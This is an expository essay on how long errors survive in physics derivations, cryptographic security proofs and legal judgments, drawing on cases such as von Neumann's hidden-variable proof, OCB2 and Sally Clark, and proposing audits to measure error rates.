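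In quantum mechanics, the average of a sum of two quantities equals the sum of their averages, even if no experiment can measure both quantities on the same particle. Von Neumann's argument depends on the assumption that this rule, which he called B′, also holds for a group of particles with identical hidden variables. Every particle in such a group gives the same result for a given quantity, so the average is that result, and the rule requires the results themselves to add.

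The results of measuring an electron's spin along two perpendicular directions can't add up to the result of measuring their sum. In suitable units, measuring the spin along the *x* direction gives +1 or −1, and so does measuring it along *y*. Quantum mechanics represents the sum of the two by √2 times the spin along the diagonal between them, so measuring the sum gives +√2 or −√2. But adding a result for *x* to a result for *y* gives 2, 0 or −2.

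The mistake is to apply B′ to particles with identical hidden variables. Quantum mechanics requires the rule only for the mixed groups that experimenters can prepare. For electrons with spin along the diagonal, for example, the sum is always √2, or about 1.41. Suppose hidden variables give about 85% of them +1 along *x* and the rest −1, and the same along *y*. Each average is then about 0.71, and the two averages add up to 1.41, although no single electron's two values do.

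The philosopher and physicist Grete Hermann published this objection in 1935. She wrote that the proof "stands or falls" with the addition rule, and that nobody could infer the rule for smaller groups picked out by some new feature. Assuming the rule meant assuming that no such feature existed, which was what the proof was supposed to show. Her work stayed largely unknown, according to *Hidden Variables* (2024), and most physicists went on accepting the proof. In 1952 David Bohm published a working hidden-variable theory. John Bell made Hermann's objection again in 1966, without knowing of her paper, and constructed a simple hidden-variable model for the spin of one particle. In *Hidden Variables and the Two Theorems of John Bell* (1993), David Mermin calls von Neumann's assumption so silly that one wonders whether those who cited the proof had ever studied it.

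This error survived for three years if Hermann's paper counts as its public discovery, and 34 if Bell's does. Voevodsky worried that mathematicians would ignore a correct refutation if the original author had a better reputation, and something similar seems to have happened here. No experiment could have helped Hermann, because the dispute was about what follows from quantum mechanics, and everybody agreed on what it predicts.

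Some scholars deny that von Neumann made a mistake. Dieks (2018), in *Von Neumann's Impossibility Proof*, builds on work by Jeffrey Bub to argue that B′ is a definition and so can't be false. If nobody can measure two quantities together, the meaning of their sum is unclear, and on this reading von Neumann defined the sum as whatever quantity has the right average. He would then have proved only that a hidden-variable theory cannot represent physical quantities in the way quantum mechanics does, a true conclusion that Bohm's theory supports. Dieks also quotes von Neumann's remark that it would be an exaggeration to say causality was finished.

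Mermin and Schack (2018), in *Homer nodded*, reply that another of von Neumann's assumptions already defines the sum. Quantum mechanics represents each quantity by a mathematical object called an operator, and operators can always be added. Since the sum is defined without B′, B′ is a substantive claim about averages and may be false. They add that von Neumann himself used the operator definition in his derivation. When he considered which assumptions a hidden-variable theory would have to give up, he named the two about operators and overlooked B′.

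Mermin and Schack seem right about the logic, and Dieks is right that later accounts overstated von Neumann's claim. Both sides accept that the theorem follows from its four assumptions. An auditor who checked only the mathematics would therefore find no error, while one who also checked the conclusion would have to decide what von Neumann meant by it.

### A false theorem about two Higgs doublets

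The standard theory of particle physics contains one set of Higgs fields, called a doublet. Physicists have long studied a possible extension with two. Such a model is unstable unless the energy of its fields has a lower limit. In 2006, Maniatis, von Manteuffel, Nachtmann and Nagel published a theorem for deciding when this condition holds, in a paper that became a standard reference. Tooby-Smith (2026), in *Formalizing the stability of the two Higgs doublet model potential into Lean*, tried to add the 2006 paper's results to a library of formalized physics and found that the main stability theorem is false.

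The energy can be written as *K* × *J*₂ + *K*² × *J*₄. *K* is the overall size of the fields and is positive, while *J*₂ and *J*₄ depend only on a direction **k**, a list of three numbers (*k*₁, *k*₂, *k*₃) whose squares add up to at most 1. The 2006 paper claimed that the model is stable exactly when, for every direction, either *J*₄ is positive, or *J*₄ is zero and *J*₂ is not negative. This looks right because the *K*² term dominates for large *K*, and when *J*₄ is zero, only the *J*₂ term remains.

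The test guarantees a lower limit on the energy in each direction, but stability requires a single limit for all directions together. Tooby-Smith's counterexample has *J*₂ = *k*₂ and *J*₄ = (1 − *k*₁)². Every direction passes the test, since *J*₄ is zero only when *k*₁ = 1, which forces *k*₂ to be zero too. If **k** approaches that direction along a circle, with *k*₁ = cos θ and *k*₂ = −sin θ, the lowest energy for a given θ is −*J*₂²/(4*J*₄), which is close to −1/θ² when θ is small. It is about −100 at θ = 0.1 and −10,000 at θ = 0.01, so the energy has no lower limit overall.

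The theorem fails only in what the 2006 paper calls the marginal case, on the border between stable and unstable models. Tooby-Smith expects little damage to later work, both for that reason and because many physicists test stability with the *K*² term alone, which the error does not affect. He also proved a correct condition, but it is harder to use because it requires finding one constant that works for every direction. The false theorem had stood for 20 years, and an experiment could hardly have exposed it, because it concerns the mathematics of a model that may not describe nature.

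This was one of the first physics research papers anyone had tried to formalize, and Tooby-Smith chose it because he expected it to be easy and correct. He raises the worrying possibility that many other papers contain such errors, which is reasonable, but one case isn't enough to estimate how many do. If physicists had formalized five randomly chosen papers and found one false theorem, the true rate could still lie anywhere between about 0.5% and 72%. The case is evidence against such errors being extremely rare. If one paper in a thousand had a false main theorem, there would be only a 0.5% chance of finding one in the first five.

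### Errors in experts' own solutions

Physics problems with definite answers, which researchers have also used in debate experiments, provide further evidence of how often experts make mistakes. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) collects 50 unpublished research calculations from specialists, who also supplied the answers. A typical problem would take a world expert about a day or less. Many contributors adapted a calculation from one of their own recent papers, so they were already familiar with the material.

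OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, with access to the web and programming tools, solved 49 of the 50. Graders had initially marked several more of its answers wrong, but on rechecking, the contributors found subtle errors in their own solutions. In every such case, the corrected solution matched the model's. Even three such cases would mean that 6% of the experts' original answers were wrong.

That figure is a minimum if the contributors rechecked only the answers that differed from the model's, because they would have missed any mistake the model also made. But no referee had seen these private solutions and no colleague had used them, so their error rate may be higher than that of published work. Some of the answers were wrong even though the contributors had been asked for ones that were easy to verify.

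Large-scale recalculation also looks practical, since Astra cost less than $3 per problem on average. Other models made mistakes that would matter in an audit. Two took formulas from a paper about five-dimensional spacetime and applied them unchanged to a four-dimensional problem, and one made an early sign error that spread through a set of linked problems.

### Counting the errors in untested derivations

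The errors in the electron and muon calculations, which measurement could at least partly test, lasted six or seven years. The Higgs theorem stood for 20 years, and most physicists accepted von Neumann's argument for about 30. Kahneman, Klein and Schneier would expect this pattern, but these are four well-known cases, not a random sample.

An audit could test the pattern by comparing two random samples of published derivations, 400 whose results experimenters have since measured precisely and 400 whose results nobody has measured. If about one in ten were wrong, these samples would give each error rate to within three percentage points and the difference between them to within about four. The auditors would need to match the samples by age and citations, because physicists tend to measure quantities that many of them already care about, and derivations of those quantities also get more readers.

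At least two people or AI systems should recalculate each result without seeing the published answer. They should use different software and, where possible, different starting formulas, since a shared program misled Hayakawa and Kinoshita, and a shared formula misled Kinoshita and Feynman. As in the mathematics audit, the original authors should be able to reply, since some disagreements will come from differing conventions.

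Recalculation would catch errors like Karplus and Kroll's but could miss errors in general claims. *PHYRD* (2026), a benchmark that tests whether AI systems can rederive published results in theoretical physics, warns that numerical agreement alone does not show that an analytical argument is valid. For example, a computer search through random two-doublet models would almost never land exactly on the border where the 2006 theorem fails. The auditors would need the formal check proposed earlier for theorems when a paper claims that something holds in every case. For arguments like von Neumann's, they would also need to record separately what the theorem proves and what its author concluded from it.

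## Cryptography: do attackers find what reviewers miss?

Cryptographers publish proofs that their schemes are secure, and other people try to break the schemes. A successful attack is a clearer test than most measurements in physics, because it refutes the claim of security outright. Even so, some of the best-known errors in security proofs lasted more than a decade, which is longer than we would expect if outside tests exposed errors quickly.

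### What a security proof shows

Nobody knows how to prove outright that a practical signature scheme is unbreakable. Instead, cryptographers give a *security reduction*, a proof that anyone who could break the scheme could also solve a problem that cryptographers believe is hard. *Critical Perspectives on Provable Security* (Koblitz and Menezes, 2019) uses the Full Domain Hash signature scheme as an example, and a toy version of it fits in a few lines.

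Suppose everyone can cube a number and keep the remainder after division by 33, but only Alice can reverse this function. (Anyone could reverse it with 33, so real schemes use numbers hundreds of digits long.) To sign a message, Alice puts it through a public hash function, which turns any message into a random-looking number, and then reverses the cubing function to find that number's cube root. If the hash is 5, her signature is 14, because 14³ = 2,744, which leaves a remainder of 5 when divided by 33.

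Suppose somebody writes a program that forges Alice's signatures. Bob, who doesn't know her secret, can find the cube root of 5 by running the program and supplying the hashes and signatures it requests.

1. When the program asks for the hash of a message, Bob picks a random number, say 4, and cubes it. The remainder is 31, so he replies that the hash is 31.
2. If the program then asks for Alice's signature on that message, Bob answers 4, which is valid.
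3. For one message, chosen at random, he replies that the hash is 5.
4. If the program forges a signature on that message, the forgery is 14, the cube root Bob wanted.

So if cube roots are hard to find, signatures are hard to forge. The proof treats the hash function as a source of random answers, an idealization called the *random oracle model*.

A reduction can fail its users because a step is wrong, the theorem covers less than they suppose, or the hard problem turns out to be easy. The theorem for Full Domain Hash is correct but covers less than it seems to. Its proof uses a signature forger to find modular cube roots, which requires guessing which message will be forged. If the forger asks for *q* hashes, this takes about *q* runs. A forger that computes 2⁶⁰ hashes takes at least 2⁶⁰ steps per run, so finding a cube root this way takes at least 2¹²⁰ steps. If known methods already find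 cube roots in 2⁸⁰ steps, the theorem does not rule this forger out.

The same failure had worse consequences in Bluetooth. In 2009 Yehuda Lindell published what he called a rigorous proof of security for one of the methods Bluetooth devices use to agree on a secret key. Each device sends the other a point (*x*, *y*) on a curve. Both then display a six-digit code, and the owner checks that the codes match, which should expose any tampering. In Lindell's proof the code depends on both coordinates, but in the real protocol it depends only on *x*. Nine years later Eli Biham and Lior Neumann showed that an intruder could set both *y* coordinates to zero without changing the codes. One time in four, the devices would then agree on a key of zero, which the intruder would also know.

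### OCB2

Phillip Rogaway published OCB2 in 2004 as a method of *authenticated encryption*, which keeps a message secret and lets the receiver detect tampering. OCB2 is built on a *block cipher*, a component such as AES that scrambles 128 bits at a time under a secret key. According to Rogaway's theorem, if the block cipher is secure, OCB2 is secure until it has processed an enormous amount of data. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) made OCB2 a standard in 2009.

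OCB2 combines each block of the message with a mask that depends on the block's position, then encrypts the result. For every block except the last, it masks the output as well. Minematsu (2018) explains in *An Analysis of Parallelizable Authenticated Encryption* that Rogaway's proof treated masking and encrypting as a single component with two settings, one mask or two. Rogaway proved the component secure provided that nobody uses both settings at the same position within one message. He then argued that OCB2 is secure because the component is, without showing that OCB2 always meets this condition.

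The sender does meet this requirement, since a block is either last or not. But an attacker can take the encryption of a two-block message and send the receiver an altered version that is one block long. The sender used two masks on the first block, but the receiver uses only one because that block is now the last. If the original message has a suitable form, the receiver accepts the forgery every time.

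Inoue and Minematsu (2018), in *Cryptanalysis of OCB2*, reported this attack 14 years after the proof appeared. They thought OCB2 still kept messages secret, but by 14 November 2018 Bertram Poettering and Tetsu Iwata had shown that attackers could read messages too. The four combined their results in a paper also titled *Cryptanalysis of OCB2* (Inoue, Iwata and colleagues, 2019), which reports that ISO was removing the scheme from its standards.

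Inoue and Minematsu found the error in OCB2's proof by reading it, and according to Minematsu, this small flaw led them to the attack. Rogaway had dealt with the faulty step briefly, in a remark about formalizing an intuition, so it probably looked routine. Mathematics referees tend to skip such steps too. Earlier studies of the OCB family had mostly examined what happens when users exceed the theorem's limits, for example by encrypting too much data or reusing a number meant to be used once. Inoue and Minematsu showed that OCB2 fails even within those limits.

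The theorem was false, but the design needed only a small change. The proof works if the last block also gets two masks.

### OAEP and XCB

Mihir Bellare and Phillip Rogaway introduced OAEP in 1994 as a way of scrambling a message before encrypting it, usually with RSA. It became the industry standard for RSA encryption. Cryptographers wanted it to withstand an attacker who can have other ciphertexts decrypted, even after seeing the target ciphertext. Bellare and Rogaway proved that OAEP had a property they called plaintext awareness, which means roughly that nobody can produce a valid ciphertext without knowing the message inside. They stated without proof that this property was enough to stop such an attacker.

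In *OAEP Reconsidered*, Shoup pointed out that the argument did not account for the hash values that went into the target ciphertext, which the attacker had not computed. In principle, an attacker might alter the target into another valid ciphertext without knowing what it contained, and then ask for its decryption. Bellare and Rogaway had shown only that OAEP resists attackers who stop asking for decryptions once they receive the target.

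Shoup also showed that no standard reduction could close the gap for OAEP in general. RSA-OAEP is still secure, "essentially by accident, rather than by design", because of algebraic properties special to RSA. Shoup proved this for one version of RSA, and *RSA-OAEP is Secure under the RSA Assumption* (Fujisaki, Okamoto and colleagues, 2000) proved it in general. The reduction in that paper is slow, so it guarantees less at typical key sizes than the original theorem seemed to. But the scheme people used was sound, so attacking it would not have exposed the error in its original proof.

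XCB, a method for encrypting disk sectors, fared worse. David McGrew and Scott Fluhrer published a version with a security proof in 2007, and the engineering body IEEE included it in a standard in 2010. In 2013 Debrup Chakraborty and colleagues showed that it was insecure for messages that do not divide into whole blocks. They restricted XCB to whole blocks and gave a new proof, which was also wrong.

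*Breaking, Repairing and Enhancing XCBv2 into the Tweakable Enciphering Mode GEM*, by Bhati, Verbauwhede and Andreeva, shows that both proofs wrongly assumed that adding two good hashes gives another good hash. XCB's two hashes use the same secret key, so they can cancel each other out. If the hashes were identical, for example, the kind of addition XCB uses would always give zero. An attacker who could have one related sector decrypted and another encrypted could recover all but one block of the target sector.

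Bhati and colleagues first proposed a repair with its own proof. Wang, Mao and colleagues broke the repair and every earlier version in *How to Recover the Full Plaintext of XCB*. Bhati and colleagues later found the flaw in their own proof. Wang's team started from the design, noticing that for one-block messages XCB behaves like LRW1, an older construction with a known weakness.

### How long the errors lasted

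Koblitz and Menezes list ten notable security proofs that turned out to be faulty. The table adds OCB2 and the second XCB error, and dates the OAEP and first XCB errors from their earliest public reports.

| Proof | Published | Error reported | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
| OAEP | 1994 | 2000 | 6 |
| Coron's proof for signature schemes | 2002 | 2012 | 10 |
| Boneh and Franklin's identity-based encryption | 2003 | 2005 | 2 |
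| GCM authenticated encryption | 2004 | 2012 | 8 |
| OCB2 | 2004 | 2018 | 14 |
| HMQV key agreement | 2005 | 2007 | 2 |
| CBC-MAC message authentication | 2005 | 2016 | 11 |
| Triple encryption | 2006 | 2009 | 3 |
| XCB, partial blocks | 2007 | 2013 | 6 |
| XCB, shared hash key | 2007 | 2024 | 17 |
| XLS encryption | 2007 | 2014 | 7 |
| Building an ideal cipher from a random oracle | 2008 | 2011 | 3 |

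The ten errors on Koblitz and Menezes's list survived for a median of six years, close to the survival times of the electron and muon errors and far below the 41 years of Roos's theorem. But security proofs became central to cryptography only in the late 1990s, so a list compiled around 2020 could not contain an error that had lasted 40 years.

Koblitz and Menezes blame the way cryptographers publish. Most papers go to conferences with strict deadlines, and the proofs are usually in appendices that reviewers are not expected to read. Seven of the ten faulty proofs appeared at Crypto and Eurocrypt, two of the field's most prestigious conferences. The number of papers posted each week to cryptography's main preprint server rose from fewer than four in 2002 to 24 in 2018.

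A few careful readers find a large share of the errors. Mridul Nandi of the Indian Statistical Institute and his coauthors have found flaws in about a dozen proofs. Of the ten whose outcomes Koblitz and Menezes describe, cryptographers repaired or replaced six, two of them with a weaker bound or a stronger assumption. The other four proofs were for schemes that were less secure than claimed, and two of those schemes were completely insecure. Four false claims out of ten is about the same proportion as among the faulty mathematics papers that Bergman reviewed, though ten cases found by one group are weak evidence.

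### An error that lasted eight days

On 10 April 2024 Yilei Chen of Tsinghua University posted a proof, *Quantum Algorithms for Lattice Problems*, describing a fast quantum algorithm for *learning with errors*, the problem of recovering secret numbers from many linear equations that each contain a small random error. Smart (2024) explained in *Implications of the Proposed Quantum Attack on LWE* that most of the algorithms that NIST, the US standards agency, had chosen to withstand quantum computers depend on this problem. Chen's algorithm did not break them, but Aaronson (2024) wrote in *That IACR preprint* that it would leave the main lattice-based systems vulnerable to one further improvement.

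Specialists began checking at once. Omri Shmueli posted a note reporting a bug, which Chen said was not a problem. Smart published notes on 15, 16 and 17 April about conditions in the paper that he could not satisfy, and partly resolved them with Chen. A week after the paper appeared, none of the experts Aaronson had consulted was ready to judge it. On 18 April, Chen announced that the last of the algorithm's nine steps contained a bug he could not fix. Hongxun Wu and Thomas Vidick had found it independently, according to Cryptography Engineering's *A quick post on Chen’s algorithm*.

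Readers found the error in eight days, although the paper was difficult and its methods were unfamiliar. They could not have exposed it by running the algorithm, because no quantum computer was large enough. Schneier (2024), in *New Lattice Cryptanalytic Technique*, gave that as a reason to distrust the algorithm.

High stakes alone don't explain why Chen's error was found so quickly, since GCM protects much of the internet's traffic and the error in its proof went unnoticed for eight years. The numbered steps helped Chen and his critics agree on where the error was, so they avoided the kind of stalemate Voevodsky described. But the error in OCB2 was just as localized, and that didn't help anyone notice it.

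The best explanation is that many people who knew the subject read Chen's paper in the same week, looking for a mistake because it contradicted what they believed and threatened systems they had built. Nobody has that motive when reading a proof that a trusted scheme is secure. Commenters on Aaronson's post recalled a similar claim by Lior Eldar and Peter Shor in 2016, which seemed plausible for about a day until Oded Regev pointed out the mistake. Both cases involve surprising claims about lattices, so they cannot show whether equal attention would be as effective at finding errors in a proof that everyone expects to be right.

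### When the hard problem is easy

SIKE was a method for agreeing on a secret key that its designers hoped would withstand quantum computers. To break it, an attacker had to find a secret map between two elliptic curves, given the curves and where the map sends certain points. By 2022, cryptographers had assumed for 11 years that this was too hard to do. In early July of that year, NIST kept SIKE as a candidate for standardization. Later that month, Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru published an attack that recovered the key of its smallest version in about an hour on a single processor core. The attack used the information about those points and a theorem that Ernst Kani had published in 1997.

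Here attackers found that the underlying problem was easy, which no referee of the security proof could have been expected to discover. Even a flawless reduction is useless once the problem it relies on is easy. Koblitz and Menezes record that cryptographers had already solved two related problems about maps between curves, in 2019 and 2021. Each problem had been invented to support a particular scheme.

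An assumption can also prove false without giving anyone a way to break a cipher. The Exponential Time Hypothesis, proposed around 2000, is the claim that the logic problem 3-SAT takes exponential time to solve. OpenAI's AI refuted it in October 2026 with a proof checked in Lean, and researchers posted simpler proofs within days, as Lance Fortnow reports in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026). Computer scientists had used the hypothesis to show that many other problems are hard. Their deductions are still valid, but because the premise is false, they no longer establish that those problems are hard. The refutation does not by itself break a cipher, because a method that is faster on very large inputs may still be too slow at the sizes ciphers use.

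Attackers have little reason to test an obscure assumption. Koblitz and Menezes explain that if someone solves the problem assumed to be hard, the scheme's promoters can say that the scheme itself is unbroken and publish a new proof based on a slightly different problem. In 2001 Claus Schnorr identified a problem about systems of equations that had to be hard for his blind signature scheme to be secure. Nobody published a fast solution for the relevant cases until 2021.

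### The dispute over provable security

Neal Koblitz and Alfred Menezes have argued since 2004 that the term "provable security" misleads outsiders, who take a proof to be certain and too technical for them to question. They prefer the word "argument" to "proof". They accept that proofs make authors precise and rule out whole classes of attack, but they object that cryptographers treat proofs as essential and then play down the errors in them.

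They also argue that a proof can make a scheme less safe. Hugo Krawczyk designed HMQV as a faster variant of the older protocol MQV, and dropped a check on public keys because his proof did not seem to need it. MQV's designers had included the check to stop a known attack. The proof had flaws, and the attack worked on some versions of HMQV.

Defenders of proofs answer that cryptography was worse without them. Koblitz and Menezes cite Jonathan Katz, Yehuda Lindell and Oded Goldreich, who credit rigorous proofs with turning the field from an art into a science. Katz called it "snobbery at its purest" to reject these proofs for falling short of pure mathematics. After Shoup found the gap in OAEP, Jacques Stern and three colleagues concluded more modestly that proofs need time to be validated through public discussion. Bellare and Rogaway themselves warned in 2006 that many proofs in cryptography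 had become "essentially unverifiable".

OCB2 supports both the defenders and the critics of security proofs. Its proof included the condition that the scheme violated, so Inoue and Minematsu could see where to attack and how to repair it. A record of failed attacks would not have given them that lead. But they also wrote that OCB2 was widely believed to be secure because of its proofs, which is the false confidence that Koblitz and Menezes complain about.

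Machine-checked proofs are the most direct way to address errors in proofs. A proof assistant would probably have caught the mistake in OCB2, because applying the theorem about the component would have required first showing that OCB2 met the theorem's condition. It would not have helped with Bluetooth, because even a perfect formalization of Lindell's proof would have been about the wrong protocol.

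TLS, the protocol that secures web connections, shows the same limit. Researchers published a machine-checked proof for version 1.3 in 2017, and others analyzed that version with automated tools and by hand. In 2019 Nir Drucker and Shay Gueron found an attack on one of its options, in which an intruder reflects a device's own messages back to it, misleading it about the identity of the other party. They traced the attack to gaps in earlier analyses and warned that automatic tools can produce incorrect or incomplete proofs if the model leaves out an assumption. In 2021 Koblitz and Menezes still doubted that such tools would save labor. AI has since greatly reduced the labor of formalization, which weakens their objection, but a model can still leave out an assumption.

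AI systems have also begun to find errors in security proofs written in ordinary prose. In 2025 Ziyi Guan and Eylon Yogev posted a preprint that claimed to construct very short proofs for a wide class of statements, assuming only that learning with errors is hard. Google researchers report in *Accelerating Scientific Research with Gemini* (2026) that Gemini found an inconsistency in the preprint. A definition required a property to hold perfectly, but the construction achieved it only with high probability. As with OCB2, the authors relied on a condition that their construction did not meet.

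### Comparing attack with review

The published cases cannot show whether attackers find more errors than reviewers do. Inoue and Minematsu acted as both reviewers and attackers, and most schemes have had few serious readers or attackers. When an obscure scheme survives for ten years, it is most likely because nobody tried to break it.

An experiment could compare attackers and reviewers given equal time. The organizers would draw 400 schemes with security proofs, half widely used and half not, and give each to two teams. The attacking team would see only the design and the claimed level of security. The reviewing team would also see the proof, and would report faulty steps without having to build an attack. If one claim in ten were false, the sample would contain about 40 false claims, enough to measure each team's detection rate to within about 15 percentage points. The organizers could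 narrow that margin by planting errors in schemes they had good reason to think sound.

The teams would have to count false claims of security separately from faulty proofs of true ones, since attackers can't find an error like the one in OAEP's proof. They would also have to analyze the comparison between used and neglected schemes separately. If they found many more false claims among the neglected schemes, that would suggest that years of use help remove errors. Equal numbers would suggest that a scheme's popularity is weak evidence that anyone has tested it properly.

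## Law: can an error be recognised without an answer to check against?

Lawyers can seldom test their reasoning the way a cryptographer can often test a doubtful attack, by running it and seeing whether the secret message comes out. Most legal disputes are about past events or what a rule means, and nobody can look up the answer afterwards. Some legal errors can still be recognised. New evidence may show that a jury convicted the wrong person, rereading a form may show that it names the wrong loan, and a statistician may find a fallacy in an expert's testimony. But when judges disagree about what a statute means, there may be nothing to consult except a higher court.

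### Convictions that later evidence overturned

In 2006 US Supreme Court Justice Antonin Scalia put the error rate of American criminal convictions at 0.027% by dividing the number of known exonerations by all felony convictions. *Rate of false conviction of criminal defendants who are sentenced to death* (Gross, O'Brien and colleagues, 2014) calls this claim silly, because almost nobody looks for errors in ordinary cases. About 95% of felony convictions follow a plea bargain, in which the court hears no evidence, and most convicted people never have a lawyer again.

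People do look for errors when the sentence is death. Death sentences make up less than 0.1% of American prison sentences but about 12% of the exonerations known from 1989 to early 2012. Gross and colleagues therefore studied all 7,482 people sentenced to death in American courts from 1973 through 2004. The authorities had exonerated 117 of them, or 1.6%. That figure understates the error rate, because more than a third of the 7,482 had their sentences reduced to prison terms, and the search for errors mostly stops once a prisoner no longer faces execution. Prisoners who had left death row were exonerated at about an eighth of the rate of those who remained.

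To correct for this, the researchers used survival analysis, a method from medical trials. Suppose 100 people are on death row. Courts exonerate two, then move 48 to life sentences, and later exonerate two of the remaining 50. Only 4% have been exonerated, but the method gives 5.9% (1 − 0.98 × 0.96) because it assumes the 48 would have been exonerated at the same rate as the 50 who stayed. For the real data, it gives 4.1% after 21.4 years, with a 95% confidence interval of 2.8% to 5.2%.

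The assumption is doubtful. Executed prisoners were probably less likely to be innocent than those who stayed on death row, and prisoners resentenced to life were probably more likely to be, since judges and governors sometimes commute a sentence when they doubt the person's guilt. Even if none of the executed prisoners would have been exonerated, the estimate would still be 4.1% if resentenced prisoners had 1.77 times the average chance of exoneration. Gross and colleagues think the true ratio is higher. The method also treats exoneration as proof of innocence. If a tenth of the exonerated were guilty, the estimate would fall to 3.7%, but it also misses innocent prisoners who are never exonerated, which makes it lower than it would otherwise be. The researchers consider 4.1% conservative and warn against applying it to other crimes.

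Exonerations came an average of 10.1 years after conviction, although courts review every death sentence on appeal and nearly all of them repeatedly. Many of these convictions must therefore have survived at least one appeal. In 2008 the legal scholar Brandon Garrett studied the first 200 Americans exonerated by DNA tests. Among those whose appeals produced written decisions, only about 14% won a reversal. Outside death-penalty cases, they won reversals no more often than a matched group of other prisoners, so the appeal judges apparently could not pick out the innocent.

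*Characteristics of exonerated cases of child sexual abuse* (2026) explains that American appeals generally deal with procedural errors, and that exonerations usually come after the appeals, when new evidence emerges. An appeal court that upholds a conviction has usually found that the trial followed the rules, not that the defendant committed the crime.

### The wrong loan

American lenders register their claims on a borrower's property so that other creditors know who will be paid first. They register a claim with a form called a UCC-1 and cancel it with a UCC-3. In 2008 General Motors was about to repay a financing deal of about $300 million and asked its law firm, Mayer Brown, to prepare the forms to release the property that secured the deal. JPMorgan represented the lenders in that deal, as well as a different group of lenders who had made General Motors an unrelated loan of about $1.5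 billion.

The Second Circuit's *In re Motors Liquidation Company* (2015), an appeals court ruling on the consequences, describes how the mistake happened. A paralegal who did not know the purpose of the request searched for claims registered against General Motors in Delaware and found three. Two belonged to the deal that was ending. The third, number 6416808 4, covered equipment and fixtures at 42 General Motors facilities and was the most important registration for the $1.5 billion loan. The associate in charge put all three on the list for cancellation.

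Mayer Brown sent the list and the draft forms to JPMorgan and its lawyers, Simpson Thacher. The JPMorgan manager who received them had signed the documents for the larger loan. A Simpson Thacher lawyer replied, "Nice job on the documents", and asked only to have a stray phrase, "for the Investors", removed. Nobody at the four organizations noticed the third number. The cancellation went through in October 2008, and the mistake surfaced only after General Motors went bankrupt in 2009.

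Anyone who compared that number with the loan it belonged to would have seen the error, and nobody has since disputed that it was one. Its legal effect was much harder to settle. General Motors' other creditors sued to have the cancellation upheld. Chapman's *Court Finds Mistaken Filing Terminates Security Interest Securing $1.5 Billion Loan* (2015) explains that they also sought to recover money already paid to the lenders. The bankruptcy judge ruled that the form had no effect because JPMorgan had never meant to cancel that claim. On appeal, the Second Circuit asked the Delaware Supreme Court what the statute required, and the Delaware court answered that a lender only has to authorize the filing, not understand or intend its effect. In January 2015, more than five years after the creditors sued, the Second Circuit reversed the bankruptcy judge.

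### One in 73 million

In November 1999 an English jury convicted Sally Clark of murdering her two baby sons, who had died 13 months apart. The pediatrician Roy Meadow had testified that the chance that both boys had died of *sudden infant death syndrome* (SIDS) was about 1 in 73 million. SIDS is the diagnosis given when a baby's death remains unexplained after a full investigation. A national study had estimated the risk at 1 in 8,543 for families like the Clarks, with no smoker, at least one wage earner and a mother over 26. Meadow got his figure by multiplying 8,543 by itself.

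The correct formula is

P(both die of SIDS) = P(first does) × P(second does, given that the first did).

Squaring is valid only if the risk to the next child is the same after one death as before it. The Royal Statistical Society's *Letter from the President to the Lord Chancellor* (2002) objected that nobody had justified this assumption, and that unknown genetic or environmental causes could make a second death in the same family much more likely. The mathematician Ray Hill estimated that the risk to a sibling of a child who has died is 10 to 22 times the average, according to Plus. Starting from the general rate of 1 in 1,303, he put the chance of two such deaths at about 1 in 130,000, whereas squaring that rate gives 1 in 1.7 million.

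The second mistake would remain even if the number were right. Two murders in one family are also extremely rare, so the jury needed to know which of the two rare events was more likely. In *Statement of Professor A. P. Dawid*, written for Clark's appeal, Dawid used invented numbers to show how to compare them. Suppose that two SIDS deaths occur in 1 family in 5 million and two murders in 1 in 15 million. Among 150 million families, 30 would have two SIDS deaths and 10 would have two murders. If both babies in a family have died and those are the only explanations, the chance of murder is 10 in 40, or 25%. If the medical findings were five times as likely after murder as after SIDS, the odds of murder would rise from 1:3 to 5:3, and the chance to 62.5%.

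The philosopher Neven Sesardic defended Meadow on the first point. His *Sudden Infant Death or Murder?* (2007) cites many specialists who thought a first SIDS death did not raise the risk to the next child, an opinion Meadow had also published in 1997. Sesardic argues that the risk rises at most fourfold, which would make the chance 1 in 18 million for a family like Clark's. He also found problems in the statisticians' comparison. Dawid's 2002 article used seven infant homicides for 1997, but the police recorded 33 that year. The article also squared the murder rate, although a parent who has killed one baby without being caught is far more dangerous to the next than an average parent.

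Data on families with two infant deaths seem to favor natural causes. Newswise's *Repeated unexpected infant deaths most likely to be from natural causes* reports a study that found 18 families with two SIDS deaths and two with probable double homicides. Sesardic cites a critic who thought the researchers had counted some suspicious deaths as SIDS. But Sesardic compares the two explanations in the same way as Dawid, so they disagree about the numbers. Meadow gave the jury no such comparison, an omission one can spot without knowing how the boys died.

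The error was pointed out at trial, as the Court of Appeal's judgment in *Clark, R v* (2003) shows. The defense did not object when Meadow gave the figure, but challenged it in cross-examination. Professor Berry, an editor of the study Meadow had relied on, told the jury that squaring was an illegitimate oversimplification. The judge warned the jurors that courts do not convict people on statistics, and the jury then convicted Clark by ten votes to two.

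At the first appeal, in 2000, the judges accepted that the figure did not help decide whether the deaths were natural. They reasoned that the exact number did not matter, because the prosecution's broad point was that two SIDS deaths are very unusual. They upheld the conviction because the rest of the evidence seemed "overwhelming". The Royal Statistical Society noted that the judges had not heard the statistical experts in person. The judges also repeated without criticism Meadow's claim that chance would produce such a pair of deaths once in a hundred years, which he had reached by applying a figure for low-risk families to all British births.

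A second appeal freed Clark in January 2003, mainly because of medical test results that the first court had never seen. The judges added that the statistics would probably have been a separate reason to allow the appeal. Experts had found the flaw and explained it in court more than three years before judges gave it that weight, so this failure differs from the undetected errors in mathematics and cryptography.

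### When the only test is a higher court

The US Supreme Court reverses roughly two-thirds of the decisions it reviews, while the federal appeals courts reverse fewer than one in ten. These rates can't be used to compare how often appeal judges and trial judges err, because the cases are selected differently. The Supreme Court chooses a few dozen cases a year from thousands, often because lower courts have disagreed, whereas the appeals courts must take nearly every case that a losing party brings.

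Courts also reverse judgments for many reasons other than a wrong verdict. They overturned more than two-thirds of the death judgments imposed between 1973 and 1995, according to Gross and colleagues, but most of those prisoners stayed in prison for life. If about 4% of the people sentenced to death were innocent, the great majority of the reversals concerned the sentence or the procedure.

There is still good reason to treat a reversal as evidence of error. Trial judges often rule within minutes, while appeal judges sit in groups, take months and hear lawyers argue about one narrow question, so appeal judges should usually do better. But a reversal doesn't prove that the trial judge was wrong, because the higher court prevails whether or not it reasons better. Justice Robert Jackson wrote in 1953 that the Supreme Court was "infallible only because we are final". If another court sat above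 it, that court would presumably reverse some of its decisions too.

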